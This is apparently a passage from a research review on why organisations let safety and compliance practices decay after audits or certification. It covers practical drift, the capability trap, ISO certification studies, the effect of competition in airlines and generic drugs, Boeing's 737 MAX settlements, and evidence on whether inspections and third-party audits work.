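In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures for accepting risk. The change was largely in how much damage they considered acceptable, so the case is more like Alaska Airlines' longer maintenance intervals than like decay. The same reasoning, applied informally, can produce decay, because a technician who has skipped a step many times without harm may stop seeing it as part of the job.

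Experience is a poor guide to rare accidents. Suppose a shortcut causes an accident once in every 1,000 uses, and a technician takes it 50 times a year. The technician has a 95% chance of a year without an accident and a 61% chance of ten such years in a row. A company with 100 technicians who all take the shortcut should expect about five accidents a year, even though the shortcut will always have worked for most of them.

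Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied how several groups had each drifted from the written rules before two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. He argued in *Friendly Fire* (2000) that planners write rules for the rare occasions when every group depends closely on the others. On ordinary days the groups hardly affect one another, so each adapts the rules to its own work. The helicopter crews, for instance, had got used to staying on a different radio frequency from the fighters. When the groups do meet, each assumes the others are following the written rules. Snook called this practical drift. An auditor who visits one group at a time may see only small, sensible departures from procedure and miss the danger they create together.

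The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described the pressures behind such drift in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In his model, an organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses one boundary, faces an unbearable workload if it crosses a second, and becomes unsafe if it crosses a third. Staff constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers favour those that save money and staff favour those that save effort, so the variations that persist tend to move the organisation towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counter this movement only while they last. People usually know roughly how close they are to bankruptcy or exhaustion, but they may discover where the safety boundary is only by crossing it.

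Rasmussen's model predicts that practices will slip slowly, and start slipping again after every inspection, for as long as the pressures remain. This is consistent with reports from European aircraft technicians who said they departed from the manual because there was an easier or quicker way. But the best-known evidence for drift comes from disasters, and in hindsight almost any accident can look like the end of a long drift. A better test would observe ordinary work repeatedly over several years. If the model is right, departures from procedure should grow larger over time, and newcomers should find them more surprising than experienced staff do.

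### Firefighting and the capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain how an organisation can lose a practice that everyone in it values. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors. In their model, output is the time spent working multiplied by capability, which is the usable work people get done in an hour. Capability declines unless people spend time on maintenance, training and improvement, because machines wear out and procedures become obsolete.

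When output falls short of a target, managers can ask people to work harder or invest in capability. The effect of investment lasts longer, but it takes months in a simple process and sometimes years in a complex one. Managers who need results now therefore press for more work. Staff first skip breaks and stay late. Once they have no more hours to give, they take time from maintenance and documentation.

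An example with invented numbers shows why cutting maintenance seems to succeed. A team works 40 hours a week, spends eight of them on maintenance and produces ten units in each remaining hour, or 320 units a week. If it stops all maintenance, output rises to 400. If capability then falls by 3% a month, output stays above 320 for a little over seven months, which Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period". By the end of it, the team makes only eight units an hour and needs all 40 hours to match its old output. If it goes back to eight hours of maintenance, output drops to 256 until capability recovers. A manager who is already missing a target will find that hard to accept, so maintenance stays cancelled and capability keeps falling. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

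Managers may also draw the wrong lesson from the early success. Repenning and Sterman imagine a manager who presses each worker for six more productive hours a week. Workers get two of those hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and four by cutting training and improvement work. The manager sees a gain of six hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and presses harder when output later falls. Workers have good reason to hide what they cut. At one company, engineers called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and concealed known defects. Another company responded to shortcuts by appointing "compliance managers" whose only job was to enforce its new development process.

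In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Cost cuts had reduced planned maintenance, so breakdowns had increased and mechanics had moved from prevention to repairs, which left even less time for prevention. A team built a simulation game that let staff experience this cycle in a few hours, and used it to win support for a programme of more planned maintenance. At plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of operating experience, compared with 5% at 23 similar plants that had not adopted it. Maintenance costs fell by 20% at the plants that adopted the programme and rose by 7% at the others. The early adopters may have had keener managers, which could explain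 part of the difference.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same approach in 1994, and its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. Later its pumps ran for 58 months between failures, up from 12. The refinery had no comparison site, and BP had meanwhile announced that it would close the plant. The announcement drove some employees away and may have made those who stayed more determined.

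The improvement at Du Pont was vulnerable. One member of the team warned that managers would move people to other work as soon as the problems declined, and that the problems would then return. Company-wide job cuts later limited the programme's growth. Losing staff is a particular danger after a compliance milestone, because a good result makes the people who achieved it look easy to spare.

If the capability trap is the cause, adherence should fall after targets rise or staff numbers shrink, regardless of when the last audit took place. Staff should drop preventive tasks first, and output should improve before it gets worse. More checking could do harm if preparing for it takes up time staff would have spent on maintenance. Engineers at one firm in the study thought the new development process was good but said they never had time to learn its tools.

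Most of this evidence concerns productivity, where neglect eventually becomes obvious because a worn pump stops. A later conference paper, *The Capability Trap*, suggests that the same mechanism lay behind the fatal collapse of a motorway bridge in Minneapolis. Some safety practices can lapse without a warning like the stopped pump. A company that stops reviewing who can read its customer database may lose no output, so its grace period can last until a thief gets in. Skipping the reviews does not slow other work either, which weakens the vicious circle but also means that managers will see nothing in the production figures to prompt them to resume.

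### When low adherence pays

Managers may also know exactly what they are giving up and decide that it is worth it. Let S be the yearly saving from neglecting a practice, p the chance that someone detects the neglect in that year, and L the loss if they do, including fines, repairs and lost customers. A firm that cares only about its expected profit will slip if

S > p × L

Suppose neglecting a safety practice saves a firm 2 million a year and detection would cost it 15 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected loss is 1.5 million and the firm neglects the practice, but at 20% the expected loss is 3 million and the firm complies. The firm changes its behaviour at 2/15, or about 13%, where the expected loss equals the saving.

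The yearly chance of detection, p, is the chance of an inspection that year multiplied by the chance that the inspector notices the fault. If inspectors come every two years on average and would notice the fault 30% of the time, p is 15% and the firm complies. If they come every four years, p is 7.5% and the firm lets the practice slip. A modest cut in inspections can therefore cause a firm just above the threshold for complying to stop abruptly, but it won't change the behaviour of a firm far above or below that threshold.

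Small firms also have less to lose, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. At a 20% chance of detection, a firm worth 8 million faces an expected loss of only 1.6 million, so it would slip where a richer firm would comply. The people who decide may also bear little of the loss. A plant manager who expects to move on within two years can collect a bonus for low costs and leave the fine to a successor. Competition can change both how much a firm saves by slipping and how much it stands to lose.

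Calculation and fading attention can both produce good adherence before an announced audit and poor adherence afterwards. But a heavier fine should improve the behaviour of a firm that calculates, while a firm that has forgotten needs to notice the fine before it can respond. A firm in the capability trap may know about the fine and still be unable to spare the staff to comply.

Some certified firms choose which requirements to ignore. Georgiev and Georgiev (2023), in *Decoupling of a management standard*, compared 21 Bulgarian organisations with ISO 9001 certificates. Managers deliberately disregarded certain rules on documentation and senior management commitment, even though their organisations had formally adopted the rules and auditors had certified that they complied. The omissions were targeted, which suggests choice rather than forgetfulness. They may have been harmless if managers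 dropped only paperwork that improved nothing. The study did not follow the organisations over time, so the omissions may have existed from the first day of certification, which would make them symbolic implementation rather than decay.

### Customers and the age of the certificate

The most direct evidence on which certified firms keep to their practices comes from China. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, surveyed 172 firms certified to ISO 9000, the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001. They measured implementation by asking managers how far their firm used the standard's practices in daily work, since all the firms had a certificate.

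Adherence was higher where customers cared about quality and where they monitored the firm directly. It was lower where customers relied on certification programmes and in firms that had obtained their certificates earlier.

The findings on customers fit the condition S > p × L. A customer who visits the factory or tests deliveries raises the chance of detection (p). One who cares about quality is more likely to leave, which raises the loss (L). When customers look only at the certificate, a firm can satisfy them by passing its audits. This is a problem for certification because customers use it to avoid checking suppliers themselves, and firms seem to adhere less when customers rely on it in this way.

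The pattern has other possible explanations. Customers who care about quality may choose suppliers that were already careful. Managers were also describing their own firms, and those with demanding customers may have felt more need to describe them favourably. The comparison between firms would still hold if all managers exaggerated equally, but there is no way to check this from the survey.

The lower adherence of firms with older certificates has two possible explanations. Effort may have faded as managers and staff lost interest in a certificate they already held. Or the firm may have learned over repeated audits which records the auditor asks for and the least work it can do and still pass. In that case, staff are putting their effort into a different task, and the firm's experience with audits makes its lapses less likely to be detected.

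The two readings predict different audit results. If effort fades, auditors should find more faults at firms with older certificates. If firms get better at passing audits, their audit results should stay as good as ever while independent measures, such as product defects or surprise checks, get worse. A certification body could compare the two readings using its own files and its clients' defect records. More audits of the same kind would help a firm whose effort had faded, but would do little about one that had learned to satisfy the auditor.

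However, adherence may not have fallen at any of the firms. Christmann and Taylor's survey was cross-sectional, observing each firm only once. Firms with older certificates were also earlier adopters, so the effect of age cannot be separated from differences between early and late adopters. Suppose early adopters have always followed 60% of the practices and late adopters 80%. The survey would show a gap of 20 percentage points between firms with old and new certificates even though no firm had changed. For example, early adopters might have been exporters that needed a certificate quickly to keep a foreign customer and had little interest in the practices it required.

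Following the same organisations for years avoids much of this problem. *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance* tracked US-regulated medical device manufacturers. It used FDA inspections to measure compliance and matched certified plants with similar uncertified ones. Compliance declined over time after certification. Plants that certified early still complied significantly better than their matched controls, and their advantage was larger than that of plants that certified late.

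So the early adopters in that industry were the better plants. A survey taken on a single day might have found them about as good as the late adopters and missed the deterioration. If China's early adopters also started out better than average, decay there would have to be larger than the survey there suggests, but it could be smaller or absent if they started out worse.

The medical-device result is the best evidence that adherence falls as a certificate ages, because the inspectors who measured it had no stake in the certificate. But a plant may apply for certification when it is running unusually well, and some decline would then follow anyway. The FDA also checks compliance with its own manufacturing rules, which overlap with ISO 9000 but are not identical.

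Interviews suggest that adherence can also improve over time. Danylak and colleagues heard that some companies first sought a security certificate because of outside pressure, but over repeated audits came to value it for their own purposes. Some certification teams pointed out faults to the auditor because an official finding helped them get money and staff from their managers. However, the companies gave mostly favourable accounts while the auditors' were more mixed, and the researchers suspect that successful companies were more willing to take part. One auditor recalled a recommendation that nearly became a major failure over two years because the company had not acted on it.

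### Motive, and what upkeep is worth

A firm that wants a certificate to satisfy somebody else has less reason to maintain the practices once it is certified. Jones, Arndt and Kustin (1997), in *ISO 9000 among Australian companies*, found that firms that felt forced to certify reported fewer benefits than firms that wanted to improve, though managers who resented the certificate may have rated it harshly. Firms with older certificates did not report more benefits than recently certified ones, whatever their original motive. This flat result gives little evidence that practices either became established or decayed over time, though perceived benefits are an indirect measure of adherence.

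*Internalization of ISO 9001* used a better method to examine motive and daily use, surveying the same 110 Spanish organisations in 1999 and 2011. All 110 adopted the standard early, so the results don't mix early and late adopters. Its results on early adopters contradicted earlier research, which makes motive an uncertain guide to which organisations will slip. But a survey that needs answers twelve years apart tends to lose firms that closed or gave up their certificates, and practices may have decayed most in those firms.

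Certified firms that neglect upkeep appear to miss much of the benefit of certification. Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied facilities certified to the environmental standard ISO 14001. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), the facilities they classed as poor implementers had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their environmental management systems. These facilities' environmental performance did not differ significantly from that of uncertified facilities, while good implementers performed better. A customer or regulator who treated all the certificates alike would have been misled. The comparison does not show whether the poor implementers had let a working system decay or had never had one, nor does it rule out a real difference between them and uncertified facilities.

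### How well each predictor is supported

An inspector deciding where to go next needs outwardly visible signs of which organisations are likely to slip. The table rates the evidence for each predictor by how directly researchers measured adherence, whether they followed the same organisations over time, and how easily other factors could explain the result.

| Predictor | Where decay is more likely | Evidence | Strength |
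|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the last check | Longer interval | Repeated FDA inspections of the same drug plants | Fairly strong on direction, weak on the rate |
| Merger | After a merger, though not after an acquisition | The same drug-plant records | Moderate, from one industry; the cause is uncertain |
| Age of certificate | Older certificate | Medical-device plants followed over time; Christmann and Taylor's survey; contrary interviews by Danylak and colleagues | Moderate |
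| Customer monitoring | Customers rely on the certificate instead of checking for themselves | Christmann and Taylor's survey | Weak to moderate, because careful customers may choose careful firms |
| Likely sanction | Small loss if caught, or little chance of being caught | The condition S > p × L; signs of faster decline at drug plants where the FDA had only suggested improvements | Weak, because no study here varied the penalty alone |
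| Motive for certifying | Pressure from outside | Benefits reported to Jones and colleagues; conflicting results in *Internalization of ISO 9001* | Weak |

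## What competitive pressure adds

Researchers have studied how competition affects safety and how adherence changes after a compliance milestone, but seldom both together. "Competitive pressure" can mean several things. A firm may struggle to pay for maintenance because its profits are thin, whatever its rivals do. It may be profitable but face a rival that can win customers by spending less on safety and charging lower prices. Or it may be racing to release a new product, so that each week of safety checks shortens its lead.

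These pressures often occur together, but they don't have to. A jump in fuel prices cuts every airline's profits without adding a competitor, and two rich companies can race each other without being short of money. The pressures also call for different remedies. A loan would help a firm that can't afford its maintenance, but it would do little for one that can afford it and fears that a rival will undercut it. Most of the airline studies measure profits, while the main study of drug recalls measures competition between products. Hardly any research measures races, the pressure AI developers most often say they face.

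### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and customers can't see how well either one maintains its safety practices. The table gives invented figures for each firm's yearly profit, in millions.

| | Rival maintains safety | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm maintains safety** | Firm 10, rival 10 | Firm 6, rival 12 |
| **Firm cuts safety** | Firm 12, rival 6 | Firm 8, rival 8 |

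Cutting safety raises the firm's profit from 10 to 12 if the rival maintains safety, and from 6 to 8 if the rival also cuts. The rival faces the same payoffs, so each firm does better by cutting whatever the other does. Both therefore cut and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had maintained safety.

A single owner of both firms would maintain safety at both, because their combined profit is 20 if both maintain it, 18 if one cuts it and 16 if both cut it. Rivalry therefore causes the neglect in this example. A firm that cuts safety gains 2, partly by taking customers from the other firm, which loses 4.

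An expected penalty of 3 for cutting, such as a fine of 30 with a 10% chance of detection, reverses the result. A firm now earns 9 by cutting alone, compared with 10 if it maintains safety, and 5 by cutting alongside its rival, compared with 6 if it maintains safety. Any expected penalty above 2 would be enough. The condition S > p × L still applies, but the saving S now includes profit from customers who leave the rival. The penalty has to apply to both firms. If inspectors visit only one, that firm will maintain safety and earn 6 while the other cuts and earns 12.

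Firms that compete for many years might restrain each other without a regulator. Suppose each maintains safety until the other cuts it, and then cuts for good. A firm that cuts first gains 2 in that year and loses 2 in every later year, so restraint pays if the firm values next year's profit at more than half of this year's, as most firms do. But this works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and competitors, like customers, can't see a skipped lubrication or an unread security log.

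In a race, the gain from skipping safety checks can exceed a penalty that would ordinarily deter it. If two firms race for a prize worth 100, and skipping checks raises one firm's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, skipping them is worth 10 to that firm. An expected penalty of 3 would not deter it. If both firms skip their checks, neither gains, because each is back to a 50% chance.

The game explains low adherence, but it explains decay only if something changes after the milestone. A firm whose expected penalty was always 1 would never have adopted the practice. Suppose instead that the penalty is 3 before an audit, because the firm could lose its certificate, and 1 after it. The firm will then maintain safety until it passes the audit and cut safety afterward. Competition and a temporary drop in the risk of detection together would produce decay, though either alone might not.

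### Airline profits and accidents

The best-known evidence on thin profits comes from Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990). She followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience and industry-wide changes each year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. At the rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

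The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% fewer accidents to slightly more. But when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average, the effect became larger and more precise. This is evidence against the idea that some managers are simply good at both profit and safety while others are bad at both.

The effect seems to come from small and medium-sized airlines. For the largest, profit had no clear relation to accidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may raise money more easily, or that the FAA may supervise them more tightly. She also studied 26 airlines' reports of incidents (hazardous events short of an accident) from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, possibly because airlines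 have some choice about what to report.

Earlier studies that found little link between profit and accidents are weak evidence that no link exists. They used short runs of data from before 1978, when the government still controlled fares and routes, and accidents were too rare for such small samples to reveal a modest effect. When Rose split her own data into ten-year periods, her standard errors doubled, which would have made an effect of the size she found impossible to tell from chance.

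Later research has mostly supported her. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, again found more accidents at less profitable US airlines, and the link was again clearer for small carriers than for major ones. But Savage reports in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that a 1997 study of 120 Canadian airlines by Dionne and colleagues found more accidents at small carriers with higher margins. One explanation is that an airline can temporarily raise its profit by spending less on maintenance. In the same data, small airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents.

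A bond rating is harder to improve by skipping maintenance for a few months, because it reflects how likely a company is to repay its debts over several years. *Financial health and airline safety* (Noronha and Singal, 2004) compared airlines' bond ratings with their accidents and other mishaps. A rating one full letter better was associated with a 10% lower probability of a mishap.

Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, found that US airlines were most likely to have accidents when their profits were very close to target. He studied 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents, and based each airline's target on its recent performance. BYU reported that accidents became about 7% less likely with every 10% that an airline's results differed from its target, in either direction. Madsen attributes this to people taking more risks, often without realising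 it, when a goal is just within reach. A straight line fitted to this pattern could slope up or down depending on which airlines were in the sample, which may explain some of the earlier disagreement.

Madsen found that airlines far below their profit targets had fewer accidents, which fits badly with the theory that airlines gamble on safety when they are close to bankruptcy. The finding doesn't directly contradict Rose, because an airline that has made thin profits for years may be right at a target based on its own past profits.

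*Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (Khadivar, Murphy and Walker, 2024) has the widest sample, covering 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016. It also found that profitable airlines had fewer accidents. However, the link is hard to see without statistical adjustment. *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker), a related study of 70 countries over the same years, reports a median net profit margin of 1.2% for years in which an airline had an accident and 0.9% for years in which it had none. The average margin, by contrast, was lower in accident years, at −0.2% compared with 0.1%. Differences this small could easily reflect the size of the airlines or the countries they fly in.

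Accidents are also an indirect measure of maintenance. Khadivar and colleagues report that mechanical failure was the main cause of about 23% of fatal accidents worldwide since the 1950s, and pilot error of 50%. If the same share applied to the accidents Rose studied and profit affected only mechanical failures, accidents from mechanical failure would have to change by almost a third to change the total by 7.4%. If a fall in profit also affects pilot training, as it may, the change in maintenance could be much smaller.

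Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, comes closer to measuring adherence. He counted violations of workplace health and safety rules per inspection at US airlines between 1990 and 2014, and found more after fuel prices and interest rates rose. These rules protect staff, so the finding is weak evidence about aircraft maintenance, but it does show that compliance with a requirement fell when costs rose.

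He also found that a 10% rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by 8–9% more accidents and serious incidents, or about one extra every two months. That is a large effect after such a short delay, since neglected parts usually take longer than three months to fail. The result also disappeared when he tested other delays. The violations are therefore more convincing evidence than the accidents.

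### More rivals in the market

Profits can fall for many reasons, so none of those results measures the effect of competition. The deregulation of US airlines in 1978 gives a rough test, since it let airlines set their own fares and enter each other's routes. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) compared accidents before and after deregulation. The yearly number of accidents kept falling, and from 1978 to 1986 it was about 30% below its earlier trend. Raghavan and Rhoades used data from a longer period and found that accidents per departure had been rising since 1978. Neither comparison can separate the effect of competition from the effects of other changes, such as better navigation equipment, busier airports and many new airlines.

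Stamolampros measured competition each month with an index of market concentration, which rises when a few airlines carry most of the passengers. Accidents were more common when the market was less concentrated, which is consistent with competition reducing safety. The result was significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence.

Generic drugs provide a better test, because different companies sell versions of the same medicine. *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) measured competition from the FDA's list of approved drugs, the Orange Book, and compared it with 939 recalls by 64 firms between 2002 and 2014. Products with more competition had more recalls for manufacturing faults that can injure or kill patients. They had fewer recalls for minor faults such as small labelling errors,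 where managers have more freedom to decide whether to recall.

*Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry* (Roddel, 2018) reports that the researchers think competition leads firms to relax their manufacturing standards and makes managers more willing to overlook minor faults. The drop in minor recalls is more likely to reflect underreporting than fewer minor faults, because it would be odd for small mistakes to become rarer while dangerous ones became more common. If so, competition can hide some of the faults that would reveal decay.

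The study doesn't show whether the faults began after a plant's last inspection. Medicines with many competitors also tend to be older and cheaper, and they may be made on old equipment, which could cause recalls even if staff followed every procedure.

Brookings' *When cheap becomes fragile* (2026), adapted from testimony to a US Senate committee, describes how price pressure could reduce quality in generic drug manufacturing. It reports that prices of most generic drugs fell by 10–15% a year in 2017 and 2018 and by 5–10% a year by 2021. Four buying groups purchase more than 90% of the generics sold through pharmacies, and their contracts often oblige a manufacturer to match any competitor's lower price. Manufacturers may respond by employing fewer quality staff, doing fewer internal audits or giving the same people responsibility for both output and quality. A factory line may also switch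 between 20 or 30 products in a year, and poor cleaning at any switch can contaminate the next product.

Brookings also reports that 11% of drugs priced under $1 are in shortage, compared with 1% of those priced at $500 or more. This fits the argument, but cheap drugs differ from expensive ones in many ways, including how many factories make them. The account also shows that powerful buyers, as well as rival sellers, can push prices down. To relieve that pressure, a regulator might have to change how pharmacies and hospitals buy drugs, and reducing the number of manufacturers could make shortages worse.

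### Boeing after its 2021 settlement

People often cite Boeing's 737 MAX first as an example of competition damaging safety. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because employees had misled the FAA about flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. In January 2021 Boeing and the department signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government would drop the charge after three years if Boeing met its terms. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines, and to strengthen its programme for preventing and detecting fraud. It also had to meet prosecutors at least every quarter and report to them every year, but the agreement did not require an independent monitor.

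On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years were up, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 on an Alaska Airlines flight. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an exit that the airline didn't need. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 to allow a repair to nearby rivets, and nobody had recorded its removal. In its final report in 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA for not making Boeing fix repeated problems in how staff documented the removal of parts.

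After the accident, the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and spent six weeks auditing Boeing and its main fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. In March 2024 the agency reported multiple cases in which the companies had allegedly broken quality-control requirements, including rules on handling parts and controlling the manufacturing process.

In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing disputed this but agreed in July to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal in December. In May 2025 the department and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety and compliance. The judge dismissed the criminal case that November, leaving Boeing without a conviction. Boeing's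 duties under the new agreement, which include employing an independent compliance consultant, were due to last until 2027.

It isn't clear that any practice at Boeing decayed after its 2021 settlement. Prosecutors were to judge the company's compliance only at the end, and when they did, they concluded that it had never put a sufficient programme in place. The trouble with recording removed parts also seems to have existed for years. And because the settlement's requirements concerned fraud, a badly fitted door plug would not by itself have breached them.

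There is some evidence that Boeing's work was done under pressure. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee described intense pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo while Boeing was designing the 737 MAX. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a race. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations around the time of the door-plug accident. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that the company could keep to its delivery schedule.

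But the case concerns manufacturing rather than maintenance, and it can't isolate rivalry as the cause. Boeing had also taken on debt, lost experienced workers during the pandemic and fallen behind on deliveries. Airbus faced the same rivalry and did not have the same run of failures. Too little competition may even have contributed. Only Boeing and Airbus make large numbers of aircraft of this kind, and both have waiting lists several years long, so an airline that lost faith in Boeing could not quickly buy elsewhere.

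### When competition protects safety

In principle, competition should make neglecting safety more expensive, because customers can leave an unsafe firm only if they have an alternative. Insurers can also raise the firm's premiums, and Rose notes that pilots and cabin crew have good reason to resist safety cuts because they fly far more than any passenger.

Customers do punish airlines for crashes, but the effect is small. Savage cites research finding that US crashes between 1960 and 1985 reduced demand for the airline involved by about 10–15% of one month's traffic. In Taiwan the loss was about 22% a month for two and a half months. In studies that Stamolampros reviews, an airline's stock-market value fell by around 1% on average, or about 2.5% when the airline appeared to be at fault. A few airlines with notorious records have lost so many passengers that they had to shrink or close.

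Accidents are also too rare to reveal a careless airline quickly. At 3.42 accidents per million departures, an airline with 100,000 departures a year has a 71% chance of having none in a given year. If neglect doubled its risk, that chance would still be about 50%. Savage argues that this gives airlines little reason to be safer than average, since passengers would not notice or pay for it. An airline that cuts its safety spending saves money at once and may not face the consequences until years later.

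Drug buyers punish failures much more severely. Ishitani (2025), in *In Defense of the Middleman*, analysed inspections and recalls of generic drugs from 2000 to 2022. After a recall, wholesalers and pharmacies cut their purchases of the drug by 60%, with effects lasting up to ten years. They were also willing to pay about 2% more for a drug with a 10% lower probability of recall. Yet when a factory failed an inspection, even badly, they bought almost as much from it as before. Ishitani concludes that buyers care more about supply interruptions than about low quality alone. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to avoid recalls, but much less reason to follow their procedures when a lapse is unlikely to cause one.

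Thin profits weaken even this penalty. Suppose that neglecting a practice adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a recall, and that a recall costs the manufacturer 60% of its sales of a drug for five years. The loss equals three years' profit, so neglect has an expected yearly cost of 6% of a year's profit. If profit is 30% of sales, neglect pays only when it saves more than 1.8% of sales. If price competition cuts profit to 5% of sales, neglect pays once it saves more than 0.3%, because the customers the firm might lose bring it so little profit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly concludes from the economic literature that a firm's reputation can protect safety where customers lack information, but that this protection weakens as firms become more numerous or their products more alike.

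The effect of competition on quality may depend largely on whether firms can compete on price. Ball and colleagues note that research finds competition improves quality where a regulator fixes the price, since firms can then compete only on quality. Where firms set their own prices, the results are mixed.

Organisations without commercial rivals also let their standards slip. NASA had no competitor for the shuttle's passengers when its engineers came to accept damaged seals. The FAA has no competitor, yet it let key inspections of Southwest Airlines fall years behind. Both were under pressure from tight budgets or schedules, but nobody was threatening to take their customers, so rivalry isn't necessary for this kind of drift.

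### How much of the decay competition explains

No study gives a percentage, because none has measured how fast adherence falls after a milestone in markets with more and less competition. The drug industry has the data to do it. Researchers could combine the inspection records that Anand and his co-authors used with a count of the rivals for each plant's products, and estimate

inspection result = α + β·ln(time since last inspection) + γ·(rivals) + δ·ln(time since last inspection)·(rivals)

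where a higher result means more serious faults. The coefficient γ would show whether plants with more rivals do worse even soon after an inspection, and δ would show whether they slip faster as time passes. Only δ measures what competition adds to decay. The recall study can't distinguish the two, and the airline studies measure neither.

The evidence suggests that competition makes decay worse in some markets but is not its main cause. Fading attention, harmless shortcuts and long gaps between checks are enough to produce it in organisations without rivals. Where researchers have found that financial pressure affects airline safety, the effect is usually modest, with accident or mishap rates changing by around 10% or less after a substantial change in an airline's finances. Competition probably matters most in markets like generic drugs, where buyers choose mainly on price, can't easily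 judge how carefully a factory works, and keep buying after it fails an inspection.

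## How well surveillance audits and continuous monitoring work

Buyers of generic drugs hardly react when a factory fails an inspection, so most of the pressure on the factory to maintain its practices has to come from inspectors. Testing whether inspections work is hard because inspectors often visit a workplace just after a bad accident, when its injury rate would probably have fallen even without a visit.

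### Whether an inspection reduces harm

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect, which largely removes this problem. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. Levine presented their findings to a congressional subcommittee in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). An inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The researchers counted insurance claims instead of using the firms' own injury logs because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make an inspection appear to cause injuries.

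The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. At the drug plants, by contrast, adherence slipped as time passed after an inspection. One possible reason is that many workplace hazards have a lasting physical remedy, such as a guard bolted onto a saw, while drug plant workers have to clean a mixing tank properly after every batch. Injuries are also an indirect measure of adherence, so some practices may have lapsed without causing enough harm to show in the claims.

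The study is not quite a true experiment, because the researchers did not know which firms had been in the pool for random selection and had to pick comparison firms by matching. The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as moderate for this reason.

Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a later study by the same three researchers of federal inspections that did use a lottery. The lottery covered 13,251 unusually hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. The selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over the year of the inspection and the next three years. The p-value was 0.07, so a difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time if inspections had no effect.

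Comparing the workplaces selected by the lottery with the unselected ones understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about 20% of the selected workplaces and visited 24% of the unselected ones within three years. Selection therefore raised the chance of an inspection by only about 56 percentage points. Dividing the 3% reduction by 0.56 gives a reduction of about 5% per inspection, though this is approximate because the unselected workplaces were generally inspected later. Each inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and, by the researchers' more cautious estimate, prevented about 0.8 serious injuries, or about $4,250 per injury prevented.

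Government inspections probably reduce harm by between a few per cent and 10 per cent. Surveillance audits by private certification bodies may do less, because these bodies depend on fees from the firms they audit and, unlike government inspectors, cannot fine them.

### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants have to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. To safeguard the audits, the rules barred firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator recertified audit teams every two years. Yet auditors often charged less than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that some never took them.

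*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. Half the plants, chosen at random, had to use the auditor they were assigned. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the real cost of the work. Staff from an independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

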